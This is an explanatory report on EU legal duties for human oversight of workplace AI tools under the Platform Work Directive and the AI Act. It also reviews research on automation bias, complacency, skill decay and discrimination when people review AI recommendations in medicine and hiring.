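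Suppose an employee at a delivery company reviews suspended accounts and reinstates a quarter of them. Each reinstatement takes time and contradicts a system the company paid for, so a manager may start to see the employee as slow or difficult. Under Article 10, the company may not punish the employee for those decisions. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. Article 26(2) requires an overseer of a CV tool to have authority, but an overseer dismissed for using that authority has to rely on ordinary national employment law. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements, but an overseer who moves an applicant up a ranking is not reporting an infringement.

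The directive goes further in two other ways. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed somebody's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may mean changing the system or ending its use. A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The AI Act contains no general rule of this kind for employers, although the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

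Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, EUobserver, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), 444.hu's Hungarian summary of that article, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted all of these except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status, but those laws do not in themselves provide the trained overseers that Article 10 requires.

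Germany is among the slower countries to transpose the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported at the end of September that the government had not published a draft, days after the upper house, the Bundesrat, had asked for a bill. Human Rights Watch counted eight countries without a published draft in late November. Private platforms in Germany do not yet have to comply with Article 10, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A reviewer at a courier platform in Milan should therefore already have the protection from dismissal, while someone doing the same job in Berlin does not.

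The Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over the whistleblower directive. On the day of the deadline for the platform rules, the Commission was still urging governments to implement them "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), does not find the delay dramatic in countries with recent or approaching elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. Human Rights Watch suspects that other governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the platform directive.

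### Who enforces the duties, and which fines apply

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products and AI systems comply with EU rules, supervise employers under both articles of the AI Act. They were due to begin enforcing Article 4 in early August 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, but recital 31 of the amending regulation limits this to their providers and to deployers within the same corporate group. National authorities still supervise an employer that buys such a system from outside its corporate group.

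Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority, which can act on the complaint. An employee whose company has done nothing about AI literacy can therefore complain now. A job applicant who suspects that nobody competent oversees a CV tool will be able to complain once Article 26(2) applies to that tool.

Article 99 sets the fines and treats the two duties differently. Deployers that breach their obligations under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and one with a turnover of €4 billion could be fined up to €120 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which EDRi describes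 as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. For a company with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum thus fell from €15 million to €3 million. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a different risk from a private one.

Article 4 is not in any of the three groups of infringements for which Article 99 sets an EU-wide maximum fine. SAIG's *Artikel 4 EU AI verordening geletterdheidsplicht*, a compliance guide, says deployers can be fined €15 million or 3% for failing to meet the AI literacy obligation. The Act's text does not support this, because the group with that maximum includes deployers' obligations under Article 26 and the transparency duties of Article 50, but not Article 4. Cabral (2025), a legal analysis of the original Act, also concluded that Article 99 sets no fine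 for a lack of AI literacy, and called it strange to create an obligation without one. The 2026 amendment did not add a fine.

Breaching Article 4 can still have consequences. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties and other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act, which can range from warnings to fines. An employer's exposure therefore depends on national law and may differ in each country where it has offices. The Act itself sets a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for answering an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An employer that gives an authority invented training records could therefore incur a larger penalty than one that admits to having none.

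Poor training can also cost an employer money outside the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and recommends that organisations record the measures they take. If an untrained employee repeats a chatbot's false statement about a product and a customer is injured as a result, the employer may have to explain in court why it did not teach the employee about such errors. Records may also matter under Article 26, because authorities deciding on a fine must consider the organisation's technical and organisational measures and any negligence.

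Under Article 24 of the Platform Work Directive, data protection authorities supervise the data protection aspects of the rules on automated systems, including Article 10. Fines can reach the GDPR's higher maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Once a country has implemented the directive, a platform that neglects its overseers could therefore face a higher maximum fine than an employer that breaches Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

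### The unfinished standard on human oversight

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the European standard on human oversight, logging and transparency (prEN 18229-1). It was still unpublished in October 2026.

Even a finished standard would help employers only indirectly. It would give providers a presumption of compliance that covers the system's design, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The standard may improve the controls and instructions that come with a CV tool, but an employer could not use the provider's compliance to prove that its recruiter is competent.

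Guidelines from the Commission would be more useful to employers. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26, and under recital 40 of the amending regulation it should have support for the high-risk rules ready in good time. But the new application dates will not move automatically if the guidelines or the standard are late. An employer that waits for both before choosing and training its overseers could run out of time before December 2027.

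## Why do people miss the errors of an AI tool?

An overseer may have all the authority and controls that the AI Act calls for and still approve a wrong output. People sometimes follow a tool's wrong advice, or fail to act because it didn't alert them. They also check a usually reliable system less often, lose concentration over a long shift, or have too little time. Over months or years, they may lose the skill they need to judge the output. An employer needs to know which of these is happening, because telling a recruiter to stay alert won't help if she has only forty seconds to review each CV.

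People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output. If a tool is rarely wrong, a reviewer has many more chances to spoil a good output than to correct a bad one, so a careful reviewer can make the results worse.

### Following wrong advice and waiting for alerts

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, according to a definition from earlier research used in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice, for example when a recruiter rejects a good applicant because of a low score. An omission error is overlooking a problem that the system failed to detect, for example when a recruiter misses a forged certificate because the tool raised no warning.

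*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, describes an early experiment on AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and placed each in a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast images. They believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

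| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists brain scans on which an AI tool had sometimes marked aneurysms that weren't there. Here too, the false findings swayed the inexperienced radiologists most.

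The mammography figures don't measure how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in a hospital. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

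A crossover experiment published in October 2023 separates the two, because its participants also worked without AI. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI tool's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes with it, and in 132 of these the AI was also wrong and the clinician diagnosed the same scan correctly without it.

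Automation bias probably didn't cause all 132 of those mistakes. In 1.7% of readings, the clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI was wrong, but in another 0.8% they changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one even though the AI was wrong. People evidently change their minds about difficult scans for other reasons too.

The tool helped clinicians without sports medicine training the most, but also led them to make the most new mistakes. They corrected about 36 mistakes each with its help and made 4.5 new ones, while sports medicine experts corrected about 4 and made 1.6.

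Before the test, the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely completely on the tool. Yet all 20 who were interviewed afterwards denied that the tool had misled them. An employer therefore can't measure automation bias by asking staff whether they have it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of Article 14's rule on awareness of the bias. The clinicians in the knee study were aware that AI makes mistakes but didn't think those mistakes had affected them.

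Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no advice to question. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the AI. The missing prompt apparently changed how they searched the image as well as what they concluded. The experiment was small and contained unusually many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary screening.

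People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An employer that replaces an AI recommendation with a colleague's may therefore still have much of the same problem. People may also accept wrong advice selectively, for example when it fits a stereotype.

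### Checking less, losing concentration and running out of time

A recruiter who reads a CV but then defers to the tool's score shows automation bias, while one who no longer opens the CV has become complacent. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as a failure to monitor an automated system adequately, and report that it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias in AI-based personnel* finds that how intensively people verified an AI tool's preselection of job applicants influenced the quality of their decisions.

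Having other tasks to do seems to matter as much as trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues with a simulated flight task. Participants who monitored the engine readings themselves detected over 70% of failures. When automation took over the monitoring while they steered and managed fuel, they noticed far fewer of the failures it missed. This drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

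Merritt and colleagues note that neglecting a reliable system can be rational. If a CV tool is nearly always right, an hour of interviews may well do more good than an hour rechecking its scores. This is risky because the recruiter sees the time saved every day but never hears from good applicants who didn't get an interview. In earlier experiments, moving the automated display to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency, so an employer can't assume that an employee who is looking at an output is checking it.

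Even people who are trying to do the job properly lose concentration. Gouraud and colleagues cite research showing that people cannot concentrate well for hours while waiting for rare, unpredictable events. In the studies they review, people's minds wandered 24% to 60% of the time. Pilots in a simulator thought about unrelated matters more often when the automation was doing more of the flying and they were not interacting with it, although they could have used the time to plan ahead.

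As the EDPS warned, vigilance declines when errors are rare, so a good tool's errors are harder to catch. Someone who reviews 200 outputs a day encounters ten errors a day if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Much of this evidence comes from cockpits and laboratory displays, where the operator can't pause the task. A recruiter should do better if the employer allows them to take a break or leave a difficult file until the morning.

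Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can miss errors when she has too little time. Suppose an employee must approve 60 AI-drafted replies to customers in an hour, and checking one properly takes four minutes, so she can check only 15. Even if she finds every error in those, she will catch only a quarter of all errors on average, unless she can tell in advance which replies are likely to be wrong. If she also has calls to answer, she will probably neglect the replies before the calls, because people with both manual and automated tasks tend to give the manual ones their attention.

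### Losing the skill to judge the output

Automation bias and complacency should disappear once the employer removes the tool, but lost skills would take longer to return. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. They argue that AI assistants could erode skills faster than older automation did because the assistants take over more of the user's reasoning. Their argument is theoretical and rests partly on research with pilots who had learned to fly manually but then spent most of their careers with autopilots. The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and handling the controls but could still do both. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures.

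Oversight needs skills that can decline when an AI tool does part of the work. A recruiter who for three years has read only the CVs that a tool ranked highly may still interview well but have had little practice in spotting promise in an unusual career. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that experts may not notice such a decline, because they still do the job and the results, with the AI's help, remain good. Junior staff who learn the job with the tool may never acquire the skill.

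Sánchez found one study that directly measured how well doctors performed without AI after using it routinely. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had begun using a tool that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the tool. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648.

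A drop of six percentage points is large for so short a period. However, the study had no comparison group, so differences between the patients or other changes over those months could explain part of it. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had just grown used to waiting for a prompt, which would be easier to reverse. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration acted without certainty on such questions when it recommended that pilots fly manually from time to time, after evidence that their manual skills were declining.

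### Rejecting correct advice

The radiologists in the mammography experiment trusted wrong suggestions too much, but they also departed from about one in five of the right ones. The suggestions were correct for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. Weighting the table's two columns by those proportions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups would therefore have done better by copying every suggestion.

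Some people reject good advice because they give it too little weight. In an experiment by economists, AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, though information about the patient did help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

A system's false alarms can also lead people to ignore its correct ones. US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who receive about seven false alerts for every true one have an understandable reason to dismiss the true ones too.

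### When review makes the results worse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, treats both kinds of mistake together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, for whom the signal is an error in the AI's output. Two rates describe how a reviewer performs:

- the hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches;
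- the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

A high hit rate alone is weak evidence that someone can tell errors from correct outputs. Someone who rejects everything catches every error (*h* = 100%) but also rejects every correct output (*f* = 100%). The theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, from response bias, the general willingness to reject.

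Suppose a tool makes yes/no decisions, such as whether an applicant meets a job's formal requirements, and is wrong at a rate *e*. Rejecting an output reverses it, so a rejected wrong answer becomes right and a rejected right answer becomes wrong. After review, two kinds of error remain. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *h* of the tool's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *h*). The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

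final error = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Say a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly rejects 10% of its correct outputs. The reviewer corrects 30 errors and misses 20, but also reverses 95 of the 950 correct decisions. This leaves 115 errors, a rate of 11.5%, which is more than double the tool's own 5%.

Review reduces errors only if the final rate is lower than *e*, which simplifies to:

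*f* < *eh* / (1 − *e*)

In this example, the reviewer must wrongly reject fewer than about 3.2% of correct outputs (0.05 × 0.6 / 0.95 ≈ 0.032) while still catching 60% of the wrong ones.

That last condition is hard to meet, because a reviewer who only becomes more reluctant to reject will also catch fewer errors. The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, *d′* is about 1.5. If sensitivity stays the same and only the willingness to reject changes, the standard model gives the results in the first three rows below.

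| Reviewer | Errors caught (*h*) | Correct outputs rejected (*f*) | Final error (*e* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity, quick to reject | 84% | 30% | 29.3% |
| The original example | 60% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Same sensitivity, slow to reject | 21% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Higher sensitivity, slow to reject | 60% | 1% | 3.0% |

In this model, no change in the original reviewer's willingness to reject would bring the final error below about 4.7%, which hardly justifies the review. To reach 3%, the reviewer has to get better at recognising errors, for example through more time, better information or deeper knowledge of the task. A manager who only asks for "more scepticism" would move the reviewer towards the top row.

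Overall accuracy can also hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using two kinds of AI support may perform equally well while applying different thresholds for accepting evidence. Comparing studies also requires checking how each one defines the hit and false-alarm rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, so its hit rate is 1 − *f* in the notation used here and its false-alarm rate is 1 − *h*, though *d′* is the same under both definitions.

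The knee MRI experiment shows that review can work well. Its published breakdown of the 8,000 readings is enough to calculate both rates, if a hit means a correct final diagnosis after a wrong AI one. The AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings. The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those, and went wrong in only 0.7% of the readings where the AI was right. The formula gives a final error rate of 3.6%, compared with 9.1% for the AI alone and 12.8% for the clinicians alone.

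Without the AI, the clinicians had correctly diagnosed 77% of the scans that it got wrong. Using it lowered their accuracy on those scans by ten percentage points. On the scans that it got right, their accuracy rose from 88% to 99%, and there were ten times as many of these. Automation bias therefore caused some of their mistakes, but deferring to the tool prevented many more. An employer that tried to eliminate deference could easily lose this larger benefit.

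Sánchez describes a trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme that also supports this. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The formula's main limitation is that it counts all errors equally. In the worked example, the reviewer prevents 30 errors and creates 95, but the review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected output. That may be true in cancer screening, where a missed error might leave a tumour untreated and a wrong rejection might lead to an unnecessary second examination. It is less clearly true in hiring, where wrongly reversing a decision can deny a suitable applicant the job. The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces the right one, which is often false when there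 are more than two possible answers.

### What fluent text changes

Errors can be harder to catch in the output of chatbots and similar tools because it is often an argued conclusion in good prose. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis or a summary of a 40-page contract may mean redoing much of the original work. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study in which people evaluated the output of several language models over three rounds, likewise attributes missed errors to a combination of plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking.

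Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since far surpassed, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. In a separate trial, researchers planted errors in a language model's advice, and these misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

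*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a study closer to ordinary office review. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw a language model's score and written rationale for each and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the reviewers that the model could be wrong and asked them to verify its output, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

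The reviewers caught 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. They were clearly not guessing, because given one planted error and one correct output, they would favour the correct one in their agreement ratings 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But if a reviewer with these rates reversed the yes/no decisions they flagged as wrong, the review would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. This threshold is *f* / (*h* + *f*), where *h* is the share of errors caught and *f* is the false alarm rate.

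The reviewers rarely revised their own scores, so they neither copied the model nor acted on every doubt. After they saw the model's comments, the average distance between their scores and the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the outputs the researchers had not altered. Part of that gain may be circular, because the person who set the reference scores had also considered those comments. The reviewers had also watched every video and formed their own opinion first, whereas an employee who receives a finished draft often starts from the AI's version.

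Explaining an AI tool's output does not reliably help people find its errors. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports an experiment in which physicians received AI advice with either a local explanation, which pointed to part of the image, or a more general one. When the advice was right, physicians were more accurate with local explanations (92.8%) than with general ones (85.3%). When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with general ones. Local explanations led physicians to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

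## Does human review prevent discriminatory decisions?

An unfair rejection is harder to spot than a missed tumour because it can look reasonable in the file. Reviewers may also share the tool's bias or have their own. In 2023, the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested for both problems with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources (HR) and half from banking. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, concludes that human oversight did not prevent discrimination.

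### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted the choices to affect real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the hiring part, the applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and solved 61 sets on average. For the lending part, they decided how much to repay on a 100-point loan that had grown to 300 points. Every 100 points were worth €4.30.

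The researchers then trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to correct for gender and nationality by reweighting the data, but they couldn't remove both biases at once, so they left both characteristics out of the fair models. This reduced accuracy in the hiring task from 91.3% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers kept no separate group of applicants for a final test.

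Each professional stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair tool and 477 had a generic one. The screen listed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Both tools added a grade, from two minuses to two pluses, for each characteristic they used, and an overall grade for each applicant. A professional with the generic tool could therefore see that an applicant had gained a plus for being a man.

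The researchers also told these professionals that the tool took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that the fair tool minimised the influence of both. All participants could disregard the grades. HR professionals earned four points for each sum solved by one of the people they hired, minus a wage of 100 points, so an applicant who solved 60 sums earned them about €6. Bankers received what one of their borrowers repaid, and no one in either profession was paid for being fair.

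### How often they followed the advice

Even when the tool graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic tools as often as the fair ones, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the fair ones.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that overseers followed AI advice in 55% of cases. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a Commission news article on the same experiment, reports that they "largely ignored" it. Both descriptions are fair, because people who never looked at the grades would still agree with them about half the time by chance. A group would reach 55% if it obeyed the tool in one choice out of ten and chose independently in the other nine (0.1 +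 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). The advice did have some effect, since better grades made an applicant more likely to be chosen even after the researchers controlled for applicants' characteristics.

HR professionals lost money by disregarding the advice. Those with the generic tool, which discriminated, hired people who solved 59.9 sums on average. If they had always followed it, the average would have been 64.8 and they would have earned about €0.84 more. Always following the fair tool would have given an average of 61.2. The discriminatory tool was therefore more profitable to follow, which gives any overseer with a performance target an incentive to accept discriminatory advice.

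### Bias from the tool and bias from the reviewer

Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The published regression implies they chose the woman about 54% of the time when two applicants differed only in gender. When the applicants differed only in nationality, German professionals chose the Italian about 44% of the time and Italian professionals about 51%. The bankers, analysed separately, showed no bias by gender or nationality.

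With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. The generic tool graded men above women and Germans above Italians, and it shifted professionals' choices towards men and Germans. With this tool, Italian professionals disadvantaged Italian applicants, which they had not done when they chose alone.

The evidence is less clear on how far the generic tool shifted choices on gender. The peer-reviewed paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. The longer report describes the change in one place as a new bias against women and in another as a reduced bias against men. Its separate results for male and female professionals are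 more informative, as they show that the reversal occurred among male professionals and that the effect on female professionals was weaker.

In all three groups, the more strongly the professionals preferred a type of applicant, the more often they chose it. Beforehand, only 17% had rated gender as irrelevant, and only 10% had rated nationality as irrelevant. The researchers conclude that people accepted advice when it suited their preferences and overrode it when it didn't. They cite earlier research in which police officers followed AI advice selectively, depending on whether it matched their professional judgement.

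The JRC data only partly support this conclusion. A recruiter who prefers men will often agree with a tool that recommends men, even without looking at the tool's grades. Evidence of selective acceptance would have to show that the same advice influences some people more than others. The stronger reaction of male professionals to the generic tool is some evidence of this. But preferences had about the same effect on choices with either tool as with none, so they seem to have mostly affected choices independently of the advice.

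This result also suggests that accurate, unbiased advice doesn't help people discriminate more precisely. The researchers looked for this effect and found no clear sign of it. It could arise if, for example, a recruiter hires a man unless the woman he is competing with would produce at least two more units of work. Suppose the woman would produce seven units and the man six. With a perfectly accurate tool, the recruiter would see a gap of one and hire the man. Without it, the recruiter might misjudge their output as eight and five, and hire the woman.

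The professionals had little insight into any of this. Despite the explicit warning, those who used a generic tool rated it as fair as others rated the fair tool. How much people said they had relied on the tool was unrelated to how often they followed it.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, seven of whom also joined workshops. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

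Thirteen volunteers' answers can't be generalised to all 1,411 people, but they show a weakness in relying on reviewers, who work for the organisation that benefits from the tool. An employee with formal authority to reject a ranking may never do so on grounds of fairness if they believe the employer wants the most profitable candidate.

The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought they were better than the AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how somebody performs in an interview. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't support this. When they chose applicants without AI, those applicants did no better than applicants picked at random. They also had only a questionnaire score to go on, and no interview.

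Fourteen outside experts questioned whether removing gender and nationality from a tool makes it fair, since other characteristics can stand in for them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that overseers justify their overrides, that organisations review these for bias, and that someone monitor the final decisions as well as the tool's output. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also suggests giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

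### Limits of the experiment and later evidence

The experiment's task, adding up numbers for five minutes, was a poor substitute for a job. The HR professionals saw six characteristics instead of a CV, and one of these was income, which workshop participants considered less relevant to hiring. They had only a few euros at stake, and no applicant lost a livelihood. The models were also simple, while many newer tools use language models that read whole CVs and can give reasons for their scores. The percentages therefore aren't reliable estimates for a real personnel department. The test was easier than real oversight in one respect, though, because the HR professionals could see that the model marked women down, which a real tool is unlikely to show.

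Later research suggests that reviewers can follow AI recommendations far more readily than the JRC's professionals did. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations from CVs of similar quality, with simulated AI recommendations. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

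The similar CVs may explain part of the difference from the JRC's 55%. If two candidates look equally good, a reviewer can use the recommendation to choose between them, and following it seems to have no downside. The participants also had only four minutes per task, whereas the JRC's professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand and received an explicit warning about the generic tool. No study has isolated these factors, so an employer can't assume that either rate applies to its own reviewers.

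*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more favourable results from real recruitment. It analyses 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, recruiters could assess a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the CV database themselves, or skip the list. Recruiters working without the recommendations treated women and men more equally than the AI did alone. Results were fairest when recruiters assessed the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

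The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also knows whom its recruiters contacted but not who got the job. The most important difference from the JRC experiment is probably that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from recruiters. The JRC showed gender on the screen, where it could directly influence the choice. Hiding gender makes it harder for reviewers to act on a preference, although some clues remain.

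The direction of bias can change too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of the ten language models tested were biased against men in at least one industry, the opposite of the bias in the JRC's generic tools. Reviewers who already lean towards women, as the JRC's HR professionals did, might reinforce such a bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, using 24,024 job postings per model. They found racial gaps of about two percentage points, and the direction reversed between model generations. A reviewer who learned to compensate for an older model's bias could therefore make a newer model's bias worse.

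### Individual review and group-level monitoring

A gap between groups shows only in the totals, so reviewers can create one without noticing. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men with similar qualifications apply to a large employer. The tool treats both groups equally, and the reviewers then change some of its results.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended by the tool | 200 | 200 |
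| Removed by reviewers | 40 | 20 |
| Added by reviewers | 20 | 60 |
| Invited to interview | 180 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 18% | 24% |

An audit of the tool alone would find no difference between the groups. The reviewers changed only 140 of 2,000 outcomes, and may have had a plausible reason each time. But 60 more women would have had an interview if they had been selected at the same rate as men.

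Rereading the files won't identify those 60 women. Of the 820 rejected women, 760 would have been rejected anyway, so a file picked at random has about a one in fourteen chance of belonging to an affected applicant. Even an affected applicant's file would probably contain an ordinary reason for rejection, such as limited experience. The rejection was unfair because reviewers overlooked the same weakness more often in men.

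The problem is visible in the totals, where the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. This fails the "80% rule", an American guideline under which a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers caution that this is only a rule of thumb and may not apply in the EU. The rule also doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.1% of the time. With 50 in each group, the same rates would mean selecting 9 women and 12 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

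An analyst should also compare selection rates among people with similar qualifications who applied for the same kind of job. If more women apply for the jobs with the fewest vacancies, their overall selection rate will be lower even if every recruiter treats everyone alike.

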